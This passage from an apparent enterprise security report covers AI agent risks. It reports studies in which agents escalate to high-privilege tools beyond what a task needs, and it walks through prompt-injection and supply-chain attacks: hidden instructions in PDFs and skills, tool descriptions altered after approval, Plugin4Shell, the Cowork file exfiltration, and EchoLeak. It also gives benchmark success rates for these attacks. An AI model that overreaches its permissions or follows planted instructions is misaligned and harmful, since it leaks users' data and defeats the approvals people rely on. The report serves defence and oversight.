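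The researchers then made the low-privilege tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, that had nothing to do with permissions. They counted how often an agent used a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still had a low-privilege one left to try. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%.

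GPT-5.2 usually chose a high-privilege tool only after low-privilege tools had failed. It chose one immediately in five scenarios, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. A company that tests its agent only when every system is working would miss most of these cases.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of excessive privileges. Such training cut a small Qwen2.5 model's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of excessive privileges rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the request is harmless. For example, a user asks the agent to read a calendar entry, and the agent opens the whole workspace to do it.

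The researchers also added least privilege to the agent's instructions, telling it to prefer low-privilege tools and to retry at the same privilege level before escalating. This reduced the problem, but it helped less after tools failed. Training aimed at privilege worked better. The models learned from examples of careful tool choice, then practised in simulation, with rewards for finishing the task with low-privilege tools. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

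Even after this training, the model overreached in more than a quarter of scenarios. The researchers tested the training only on small Qwen models and in simulation. Newer models may also do better than the 11 they tested. Still, a company that deploys an agent can rarely retrain the model, but it can often remove a tool, and an agent can't choose administrator access if no tool offers it.

Skills can also lead an agent to do more than it should. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as over-privileged if the user's request doesn't authorise it or the task can be completed without it. In one example, a skill analyses a code repository, reads settings from the user's computer and sends a report to an outside address. All of this is legitimate if the user wants a shared report that includes those settings, but reading the settings and sending the report are over-privileged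 if she only wants a summary of recent changes on her own screen.

The researchers looked for such actions by generating tasks for each skill and running them with the suspect action removed, to see whether the result still satisfied the request. Of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, 6,590, or nearly 10%, showed excess privilege. The method scored 94.5% on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, but half the skills in that test were over-privileged. If the true share is closer to one in ten, a larger proportion of its warnings would probably be false.

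In a 2025 study, Li and colleagues collected 2,562 MCP servers from one online marketplace and searched their source code for functions that use sensitive resources.

| Resource | Servers with such functions | Share of 2,562 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting other programs | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

These figures are a better measure of what servers can do than of whether they have more access than they need. A server for an outside service has to use the network, and a function can appear in a server's code without ever running. The share of servers that can start other programs is more worrying, because a server with that ability may be able to do anything the user can. One blogging server, for example, could both start other programs and copy files without restriction. A reviewer can use the same kind of search to find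 a server whose code does more than its description suggests.

### Plugin and connector settings in Claude Cowork

Companies that use Cowork can narrow an agent's reach through two sets of controls, one for plugins and one for connectors. For each plugin in the company's marketplace, an administrator chooses one of four settings, which Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* defines:

- Required: everyone gets the plugin, and nobody can turn it off or remove it.
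- Installed by default: everyone gets it, but an employee can turn it off.
- Available to install: employees can find it and add it themselves.
- Not available: employees can't see it or add it.

Setting a plugin to "Required" gives it the widest reach. It also installs the plugin in Claude Code for everyone who signs in there, so Anthropic advises administrators to review the plugin's hooks first.

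On the Enterprise plan, administrators can override the setting for particular groups. If an employee belongs to several groups, the most permissive setting applies, and "Required" counts as the most permissive. For example, if the finance group has the invoice plugin set to "Not available" but the clerk also belongs to a pilot group that has it installed by default, she gets the plugin. Anthropic says that groups are meant to give teams access to tools, "not to act as a security boundary". To block a plugin firmly, the company has to make it unavailable to the whole organisation and then grant it only to the groups that should have it.

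Connectors follow a stricter rule. Administrators can allow a connector's read tools and disable its write tools across the company. They can also set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for a particular role. If an employee has several roles, the most permissive one applies, but only up to the company-wide limit for that tool, according to Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans*. If the company blocks the tool that edits suppliers' bank details, no role can restore it. Blocking a dangerous tool is therefore safer than hiding the plugin that uses it. These limits don't cover connectors that employees run locally.

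Anthropic states that the setting that turns on Cowork also controls plugin access within it, so a company has no single setting that turns off plugins but keeps Cowork. It can restrict plugin sources with an allowlist of marketplaces, but this doesn't recheck marketplaces that employees added earlier or cover plugin files they upload. Turning off user-created skills stops the uploads. Turning off Cowork doesn't stop plugins from reaching Claude Code.

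Custom connectors, which a company adds for its own systems, often lack labels that mark tools as read-only. By default in Cowork, employees must give approval in each task for any tool not labelled read-only. If the connector for purchase orders has no labels, a clerk has to approve a simple lookup as if it were a payment.

This is cautious, but it could backfire. A company tired of the prompts might let employees approve tools permanently, and that setting also covers tools that do write. Labelling the read-only tools would be better, provided the labels are correct. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that no central authority checks whether an MCP tool's name and description fully describe its effects. A tool wrongly labelled read-only could change records without the approval that an unlabelled one would need.

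### The equivalent controls in ChatGPT

OpenAI separates installing a plugin from using the services inside it, which it calls apps. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, an employee may have a plugin installed and still be unable to use one of its apps. On Enterprise plans, administrators can also turn off plugin and app use for a whole role, a more direct switch than Cowork offers. However, once the company enables a plugin that contains only skills, other eligible employees can use it even if their role shows it as disabled.

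As in Cowork, administrators can enable an app's read and write actions separately. They can also decide in advance whether to accept all new actions the app gains, only those that read, or none. Choosing none doesn't affect actions that were already on.

OpenAI also lets some Enterprise customers limit the content ChatGPT can reach through inherited access. In SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, administrators can block ChatGPT from documents with chosen sensitivity labels. In Google Drive, they can block a whole shared drive but not a single folder. If the salary reviews sit in a drive that the accounts department needs, the company still has to correct the sharing in Google Drive itself.

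## How an approved plugin can become unsafe

The settings in Cowork and ChatGPT control who gets a plugin and which of its tools they may use. These settings can't guarantee that the plugin's code and instructions will stay as the reviewers approved them. In some published cases, the agent ran code before anyone had approved it or installed code that nobody had reviewed.

### Hostile code and hostile text

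Anthropic points out that any outside resource given to an agent may do harm when its code runs, and may also steer the model through its text.

Companies have three familiar ways to check a plugin's code, but none of them shows how a model will react to text it reads. Companies can pin the plugin to one version so that later changes don't reach users automatically. They can verify its digital signature, which shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. They can also read the source code to see what it does.

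Suppose the invoice plugin passes all three. Its publisher is genuine, its code is harmless and its version never changes. Its mail connector still brings in new messages from suppliers every day, and any of them could contain a prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes its malware checks and then loads a project's introductory file, where someone has planted instructions.

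A plugin can also contain hostile text itself, because the model reads the plugin's skills and the description of every tool. For example, a skill could include an instruction to copy each invoice to an archive address. The instruction contains no malware, and whether it is harmful depends on who owns the address, which a code review may not reveal.

Attackers often combine code and text. Researchers at the security company Snyk manually confirmed 76 malicious skills for *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026). All 76 contained malicious code, and 91% also contained prompt injections. The injected text can get an agent to run code that a person would refuse to run, and the code can then do things that text alone cannot.

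### Code that ran before the trust prompt

Developers often run coding agents in project folders they downloaded from someone else, so Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts the folder before it starts work. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the developer had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code read the project's settings during startup, and those settings could launch commands.

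The security company Check Point reported three flaws to Anthropic that put anyone who opened a project from an untrustworthy source at risk. *Caught in the Hook*, by Check Point employees Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), gives the dates for these flaws.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A project's hooks ran without separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| A project's settings started MCP servers before the developer could answer the prompt | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
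| A project's settings could send the developer's Anthropic key to an outsider before the developer could answer | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

The MCP flaw is listed as CVE-2025-59536 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 8.7 out of 10 and lists versions before 1.0.111 as vulnerable. Developers with automatic updates received the fix. The catalogue's own entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), recorded no exploitation when assessors reviewed the flaw in October 2025.

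The first two flaws let an attacker run commands on one developer's computer. According to Check Point, an attacker with the stolen key could read, change or delete files that a whole team shared in Anthropic's cloud, and run up charges.

Anthropic and Check Point describe the problem with hooks differently. In Anthropic's example, the hook runs before the trust prompt appears, so the developer has no chance to refuse. In Check Point's test, the hook ran after the researchers had clicked to proceed, but the prompt had not warned them that commands would run without further confirmation.

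Anthropic made the warning clearer and delayed reading and running a project's settings until the developer accepts. It also fixed a similar flaw involving Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, in version 1.0.39, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025). Other products still have similar flaws. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight that let a received project run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no fix at publication. Until vendors close such gaps, opening unfamiliar projects on an isolated machine is safer for developers than relying on the warning.

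### Tool descriptions that change after approval

An MCP server sends the agent a description of each tool, and the agent uses it to decide when and how to call the tool. The server can send a different description the next time it starts. Employees may never notice, because some agent software shows them only the tool's name.

In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated how an attacker could make an approved plugin unsafe. Its test server offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. At the second launch, the server replaced the tool's description with one containing hidden instructions, which made the agent forward the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. The test server had no access to WhatsApp, but the agent did through a separate, legitimate MCP server.

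PolicyLayer, a company that sells security controls for MCP, classifies this as documented research, not an attack on real users. Invariant Labs tested it in Cursor, a coding tool, but the same method works against any agent software that keeps an approval without checking whether the description has changed. An attacker could reach the accounts clerk's mailbox and the accounting system through her agent.

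No single patch can fix this, because MCP allowed servers to change their descriptions without requiring new approval. Each maker of agent software has to add its own check. Anthropic says it continually reviews the connectors in its directory. It advises companies to treat all others as untrusted. It notes that a company can read and pin a tool installed locally, but the operator of a remote tool can change what the tool does at any time.

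Anthropic also recommends running an unfamiliar tool on fake data first, which limits the damage if the tool is malicious from the start. But Invariant's server would have passed a test that ended after the first launch, so a company should repeat the test periodically.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is an open marketplace for skills, used mainly by people who run an agent called OpenClaw on their own computers. In early 2026 it was the target of a campaign known as ClawHavoc, in which attackers uploaded malicious skills in bulk. Published totals differ widely, partly because they come from different dates:

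- In early February 2026, the research group OpenSourceMalware documented a campaign of more than 30 malicious skills aimed at users of Claude Code and OpenClaw.
- On 5 February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported their 76 confirmed cases, which were not limited to one campaign. They had not had time to check every skill their scanner flagged.
- In September, *SKILLLITE* (2026) cited a figure from Cisco of over 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the marketplace.

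The 20% figure is easy to misread because ClawHub was growing quickly. If 800 skills made up a fifth of the marketplace, it held about 4,000, close to the 3,984 that Snyk analysed in early February. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub offered 18,412 skills by 9 March, when 800 would have been about 4%. The totals also include copies, because attackers republished the same skill under new names. Snyk's researchers traced more than 40 nearly identical skills to one party.

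Malicious skills stole passwords and other credentials, sent private data to outsiders, or installed backdoors that let an attacker return later. Download counts were a poor sign of safety, since attackers can inflate them and some malicious skills had high counts before they disappeared.

ClawHub responded by scanning skills after publication. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), the scan combines VirusTotal, a service that recognises known malware, with an AI model that analyses code. On 5 February, users could still install eight of Snyk's 76 confirmed cases. A skill removed from the marketplace stays on computers where people have already installed it, and a new one can reach users before the scan flags it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces hold back any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it.

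### Plugin4Shell

A company can avoid open marketplaces, review each plugin and pin the version it approved. Pinning matters because a plugin's code usually sits in an online repository that its developer can update at any time. Without pinning, anyone who reinstalls the plugin gets whatever the repository holds at that moment, so one malicious change reaches everyone who installs it afterwards (Red Hat, 2026).

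On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR reported that pinning had not worked properly in four major coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, the agents requested the approved version but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report the approved version. If the agent updated its plugins automatically, the employee did not have to click anything.

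The substituted code ran with the employee's access to files, internal systems and sometimes production environments. Reviewing plugins before approving them didn't reduce a company's exposure, because the agent installed different code from what the reviewers had examined.

AIR told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages in late September:

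| Agent | Status in late September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released 16 June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users |

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a small fix in which the agent must compare what it received with the pinned version and stop if they differ. A marketplace can't do this for the agent, but it can reduce the risk for three of the four agents by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub.

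Companies could easily have missed the fix. Digital Matters found that none of the nine items in the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 mentioned it, and no vendor had published a security advisory. An administrator who postponed updates that looked unimportant would have had no reason to install this one quickly.

AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and it notes in its report that customers who use them were not affected. Its headline figure of "millions of agents affected" counts agents that were vulnerable, not known victims. The attack also required control of the plugin's repository, which is an obstacle but not always a large one. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned repositories that an outsider could take over. Marketplaces still pointed to them for 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 installations. AIR reports 925 hijacked skills affecting 134,000 agents.

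Verifying the publisher doesn't solve this either. In June 2026 JetBrains, which makes programming software, remotely disabled 15 compromised plugins from its marketplace. It cautioned that its "verified vendor" badge confirms a publisher's identity but doesn't guarantee that a plugin is safe.

### How common flawed skills are

Audits of skill marketplaces report problem rates from under 1% to nearly half, mostly because they count different things. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts malicious code, careless code and patterns that might enable harm, such as overly broad access to files. Snyk's 13.4% covers only problems it rated critical, namely prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. Holzbauer and colleagues started with skills that scanners had already flagged and checked whether the suspicious behaviour made sense in the surrounding software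 project.

| Audit | Sample | Rate | Auditor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 skills from two marketplaces, December 2025 | 26.1% with any flaw; 5.2% with a high-severity one | First author works at Quantstamp, a security company |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 skills, February 2026 | 13.4% with a critical flaw | Snyk makes the scanner they used |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | 2,887 flagged cases, from a collection of 238,180 skills | 0.52% of flagged cases still suspicious | University researchers |

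The 26.1% is a poor estimate of how many skills are malicious. Liu and colleagues' scanner flagged 67.4% of skills for security testing, which have legitimate reasons to behave like attack tools. On the other hand, the researchers had to leave out 7,353 skills whose repositories no longer existed, and people probably delete malicious skills more often than harmless ones.

Holzbauer and colleagues report the most reassuring result. Only 15 of the 2,887 flagged cases (0.52%) remained suspicious, but this is not the rate among all skills. A skill that fits its project can still be unsafe, because an attacker can build a convincing project around it. The check also requires a GitHub repository. ClawHub, the marketplace with the highest flag rate, hosts its skills itself, so many of them may have had no repository to examine.

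These audits cover public marketplaces, where anyone can publish. A company that writes its own plugins should expect fewer malicious ones, but its developers can still make careless mistakes.

### What automated scanning can and cannot find

Scanners are good at recognising what stays the same across attacks. ClawHub's system detects known malware, passwords left in the code and explicit prompt injections. It is useful against mass campaigns such as ClawHavoc, where attackers upload many copies of one skill.

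Scanners' miss rates are harder to establish. Liu and colleagues' scanner found 82.5% of the flawed skills in a hand-labelled set, and 86.7% of its alarms were correct. Snyk's critical detectors found 90% to 100% of the malicious skills in its test and raised no false alarms on 100 popular skills. But Snyk's researchers had drawn those malicious skills from the ones their scanner flagged, so the test excluded any that it missed entirely. Zero false alarms in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or around 120 false alarms in a marketplace of 4,000 skills.

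False alarms are a large practical problem. Marketplace scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. In Holzbauer and colleagues' sample, a reviewer would have to review about 192 flagged cases to find one that still looked suspicious in context, which would take 48 hours at 15 minutes per case.

A scanner that examines only the package can't detect what the skill will fetch later. About 2.9% of the skills on ClawHub, and 21% of those Snyk confirmed as malicious, relied on outside addresses that could change their behaviour while they ran. One skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, downloaded new instructions from the site every few hours. Snyk found no attack through it, but the site's operator could have redirected the agents of 1.5 million users without changing the package a scanner would have checked.

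Another 17.7% of ClawHub's skills read content from third parties, such as web pages or forum posts. Most of these skills are harmless by design, but they can become dangerous if they read a page written by an attacker, and that page may not exist yet when the skill is approved. Anthropic therefore inspects some tool results before the model reads them.

Plugin4Shell bypassed scanning because an agent installed different code in place of the scanned, approved version. A clean scan can help a company decide what to approve, but the company still needs to control what happens after approval.

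### Keeping an approval valid

The most direct remedy is for a company to keep its own copy of a plugin in a repository that only its staff can change. An outside developer who turns malicious, or an attacker who takes over the developer's account, can then no longer change what employees install. However, the company has to review the developer's security fixes and copy them over itself. Keeping a copy also doesn't prevent changes to a remote server that the plugin connects to.

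Employees will see these copies in a private marketplace, provided they can't install plugins from elsewhere. In November 2026, GitHub gave administrators a setting to enforce this for Copilot. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, administrators can require that skills, hooks, MCP servers and other additions arrive only through plugins. Digital Matters advises companies to control who may add plugin sources and to know which repositories their pinned plugins come from.

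GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes an open standard that GitHub, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies published in August 2026. The standard lets developers build a plugin once for many agents, but each agent still installs it in its own way. After Plugin4Shell, the same pinned plugin could be safe in an updated copy of Codex and unsafe in Copilot, so reviewers have to approve the agent and its version along with the plugin.

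Somebody also has to notice when a plugin changes. OpenAI advises giving every agent an accountable owner, and this advice applies to plugins too. The owner of the invoice plugin would follow its security reports and release notes, decide which updates to install, and remove the plugin when nobody needs it.

The owner should also request a new review when a tool gains an action or a destination. Suppose the company approved the accounting connector when it could only look up suppliers, and an update now lets it edit their bank details. The clerk sees the same connector name, but a planted instruction could now redirect payments. ChatGPT's option to refuse new actions would keep the edit tool off until someone approves it.

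This rule would not have caught Invariant's demonstration, because only the text changed. The agent gained no new tool, and WhatsApp could already send messages. Companies need to save the approved wording of every skill and tool description and block the tool if the wording changes. With a remote server, they can compare descriptions but can't see whether the operator has changed the code behind them, so they also have to limit the data the server receives.

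## Instructions hidden in documents, and how often agents follow them

Even an unchanged plugin can pass text written by strangers to the agent. To judge the risk, reviewers need to know how instructions in that text lead to actions and how often current models follow them.

### From an attachment to a tool call

Suppose an email arrives with a PDF invoice, and the accounts clerk asks her agent to enter it in the accounting system. Somebody has planted a sentence in the PDF that asks for the company's supplier list. The attack takes the same path as the ordinary work:

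1. The harness gives the model the clerk's request, the company's standing instructions and the descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model picks the tool that opens attachments, and the harness runs it with the clerk's access.
3. The harness extracts the text of the PDF and adds it to the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it picks its next step. Words that the clerk can't see on the page may arrive with the rest.
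4. The model picks its next step from everything in the context. The clerk's request points to the accounting system, and the planted sentence points to the supplier list.
5. If the model treats the planted sentence as part of the job, it calls a tool to fetch the list and another to send it. The harness checks that the agent may use these tools, and runs them.

The harness can check that the agent has permission to make a call, but not whether the call came from the user or from instructions hidden in a document. The agent may also enter the invoice correctly, so the clerk who asked for it has no reason to look further. Anthropic accepts the delay from inspecting tool results because afterwards the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

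Some companies try to keep hostile text away from the main agent by having a sub-agent read the document and return only a few facts, such as the amount and due date. This helps if the harness treats those facts as untrusted. Anthropic warns that if the harness trusts a sub-agent's report more than a raw document, an attacker who manipulates the sub-agent gains more influence over the main agent than the document alone would have given.

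### Why models do not reliably separate data from instructions

Older software had a similar problem, and engineers largely solved it by separating data from commands. A database can receive a command separately from the text a customer types, so it never runs that text as a command. Processors can mark part of memory as data and block anything stored there from running.

A language model has no such barrier. It reads the standing instructions, the clerk's request and the PDF as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The harness can label where each part came from, and developers train models to prioritize instructions from the company and the user over text in a document. But this is a learned tendency, and a model may still follow planted text that is persuasive or looks like part of the task.

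A rule to ignore every instruction in a document would not work either, because much office work consists of following them. An invoice asks the customer to quote a reference number and pay within 30 days. A tender explains which forms to send and where. The clerk wants her agent to follow these instructions, and a planted one differs only in that it doesn't serve her purpose. The model therefore has to judge intent, and an attacker can make the planted instruction look like routine paperwork. The judgement is harder still when an employee pastes in the attacker's text herself, as happened in a phishing exercise at Anthropic.

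Even a vetted connector can deliver text written by outsiders. Companies usually check who can read a folder and pay less attention to who can write to it. Outside contractors may be able to edit files in a shared folder, a customer database may store whatever people type into a web form, and a calendar may accept invitations from strangers. For each connector, reviewers should ask who outside the company can put text where the agent will read it.

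### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, was an early case in a widely used office product. Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail and files. Cross (2026) notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711, let an attacker take data without any action by the user.

Researchers at Aim Labs showed that an attacker could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee an email, which she did not need to open. When she later asked Copilot about a related subject, it found the email in her mailbox and followed the instructions in it. The data leaked when her software automatically loaded content through an address that Microsoft trusted. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

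### The Claude Cowork file case

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a demonstration in which one document caused the agent to send a user's confidential file to an attacker.

In the demonstration, the user connected Cowork to a folder of real estate papers. She then added a document that appeared to be a skill for analysing such papers, of the kind people share on online forums. It also contained hidden instructions. When she asked Cowork to analyse her files with the skill, it uploaded a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account. The estimate contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, and the attacker could then ask Claude about it. Cowork never asked the user for approval.

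Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine that blocked almost every outside destination. It had to allow Anthropic's own service because Cowork can't work without it. Customers can also store files on that service, and the hidden instructions supplied a credential for the attacker's account. The network filter checked only the upload's destination, which was on its allowlist. Anthropic later wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated."

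PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In a second test, a malicious integration guide led Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, to upload customer records by the same route, so using a stronger model would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. PromptArmor says he found it in Claude's chat product, while Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) says he found it in Claude Code in October 2025.

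When Anthropic released Cowork, it advised users not to give the agent access to sensitive files and to watch for suspicious actions. Its safety guide for Cowork still gives both pieces of advice. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that it was unfair to expect people who don't program to spot a prompt injection. Neither piece of advice would have helped much in PromptArmor's demonstration, because the user wanted confidential files analysed and the upload looked like one more command in a long task.

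Anthropic responded quickly once the case was public. By 16 January, it was preparing an update to Cowork's virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). The fix was a checkpoint inside the virtual machine for traffic to Anthropic's service. It passes only requests with the token Anthropic issued for that session, so an upload with anyone else's credential fails. It also blocks a feature that could make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content on the agent's behalf.

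Anthropic put the checkpoint inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. The company also noted that the widely used isolation software had held, but the network filter it had built itself had failed.

### What an allowlist entry permits

After the file case, Anthropic concluded that each allowlist entry lets an agent use every function it can reach at that destination. It had thought of the allowlist as a list of safe destinations, but by allowing its own service, it had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

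The same reasoning applies to the services a company adds. If the accounts department allows a file-sharing site so that its agent can download suppliers' documents, the agent can also upload files to a stranger's account on that site, unless the filter distinguishes downloads from uploads and one account from another. Reviewers can start with the allowed sites where anyone can open an account, because an attacker could receive data there.

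Microsoft had a similar problem in May 2026 with its agent Copilot Cowork, which could send email to the user's own inbox without approval (Willison, 2026). The messages could include images from outside websites, and opening a message could send data to those sites. An attacker could use this to obtain links to files in OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service, that worked without a further sign-in. Reviewers would have missed this if they had classed the inbox as an internal destination because the user already has the data.

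Some traffic also bypasses the allowlist. Cowork's network limits don't cover its web search and web fetching, or Claude in Chrome, which lets Claude work in the user's browser. Data may therefore still be able to leave through these tools, even if a company's allowlist has only two entries.

In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in about ten days. One of them, Manifold Security, found that any other extension in the browser could make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Claude for Chrome waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but it never checked that a person had clicked. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude then read the data silently.

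The Chrome attack required the user to install a hostile extension first and did not involve a document. But as with instructions hidden in a document, the agent acted on a command without confirming who had given it. A company that tested its agents only with hidden text would have missed this flaw.

### Success rates in published tests

These demonstrations prove that an attack can work, but not how often it does. To measure the success rate, researchers run many attacks against the same model and count the successes. The rate depends heavily on the attacks, the number of attempts and the agent's environment, so it should appear with a description of the test.

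Much of the published evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. It built its Agent Red Teaming benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The benchmark has 19 scenarios, according to hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt to earlier failures.

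Anthropic has since stopped using this benchmark because its models' scores became too high to distinguish between them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports the model's safety tests, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios. Competition participants looked for hidden instructions that would make an agent cause irreversible harm, such as leaking data, destroying files or making unwanted payments. The final test used 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

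Attackers got Opus 5 to follow hidden instructions 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, at 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some, so this difference doesn't favour Claude.

A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker may try something new. So Anthropic also ran tests with attackers that improve through practice. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before it acts.

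| What the agent was doing | Attempts | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no added safeguards | Scenarios with a success, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser in Cowork | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

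In the first two rows, the safeguard is a set of probes that inspect tool results for planted instructions. The browser test used auto mode, which adds a second model to block dangerous tool calls. Cowork always runs the probes, so the 3.70% describes the model without safeguards, not the product. The zero applies only to auto mode, so companies using another mode can't assume the same result. Attacks succeeded in none of the 129 scenarios, but if those were a random sample of real tasks, up to about 2.3% of tasks could still be vulnerable.

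An agent's results on one kind of work may not predict its results on another. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

The published results for newer models are less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also calls it more resistant. But the card adds that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow malicious instructions in some situations. It also refused openly malicious requests from users less often than the other models in the comparison,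 despite its better resistance to hidden instructions.

OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. According to Cross, in October 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Sol's robustness was 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones, which arrive in outside content. About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded. This rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's 0.2% because the two companies used different attacks. VentureBeat found that OpenAI had tested the earlier GPT-5.5 only on connectors, and only with attacks OpenAI already knew.

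PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an outside test from November 2026, produced less favourable results all round. It took realistic professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor had found in real products. The attacks aimed to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with systems, and they succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the first 21 models, with five attempts per case.

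| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank GPT-6 Astra above Claude Fable 5.2, but they don't explain the gap between the best and worst models. Opus 5's 10.0% is five times the rate that Anthropic reported after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. PromptArmor argues that other benchmarks use simplified tasks and outdated attacks. It sells protection against hidden instructions, so it benefits from alarming results, just as Anthropic benefits from reassuring ones. Both sets of figures can be accurate because the tests use different attacks.

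### What 100 attempts add up to

A success rate of 0.1% adds up over repeated attempts, as a filter's 5% miss rate does. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%.

Gray Swan measured 5% to 6% for Opus 4.7. Other models also did better over many attempts than this formula predicts. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

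| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

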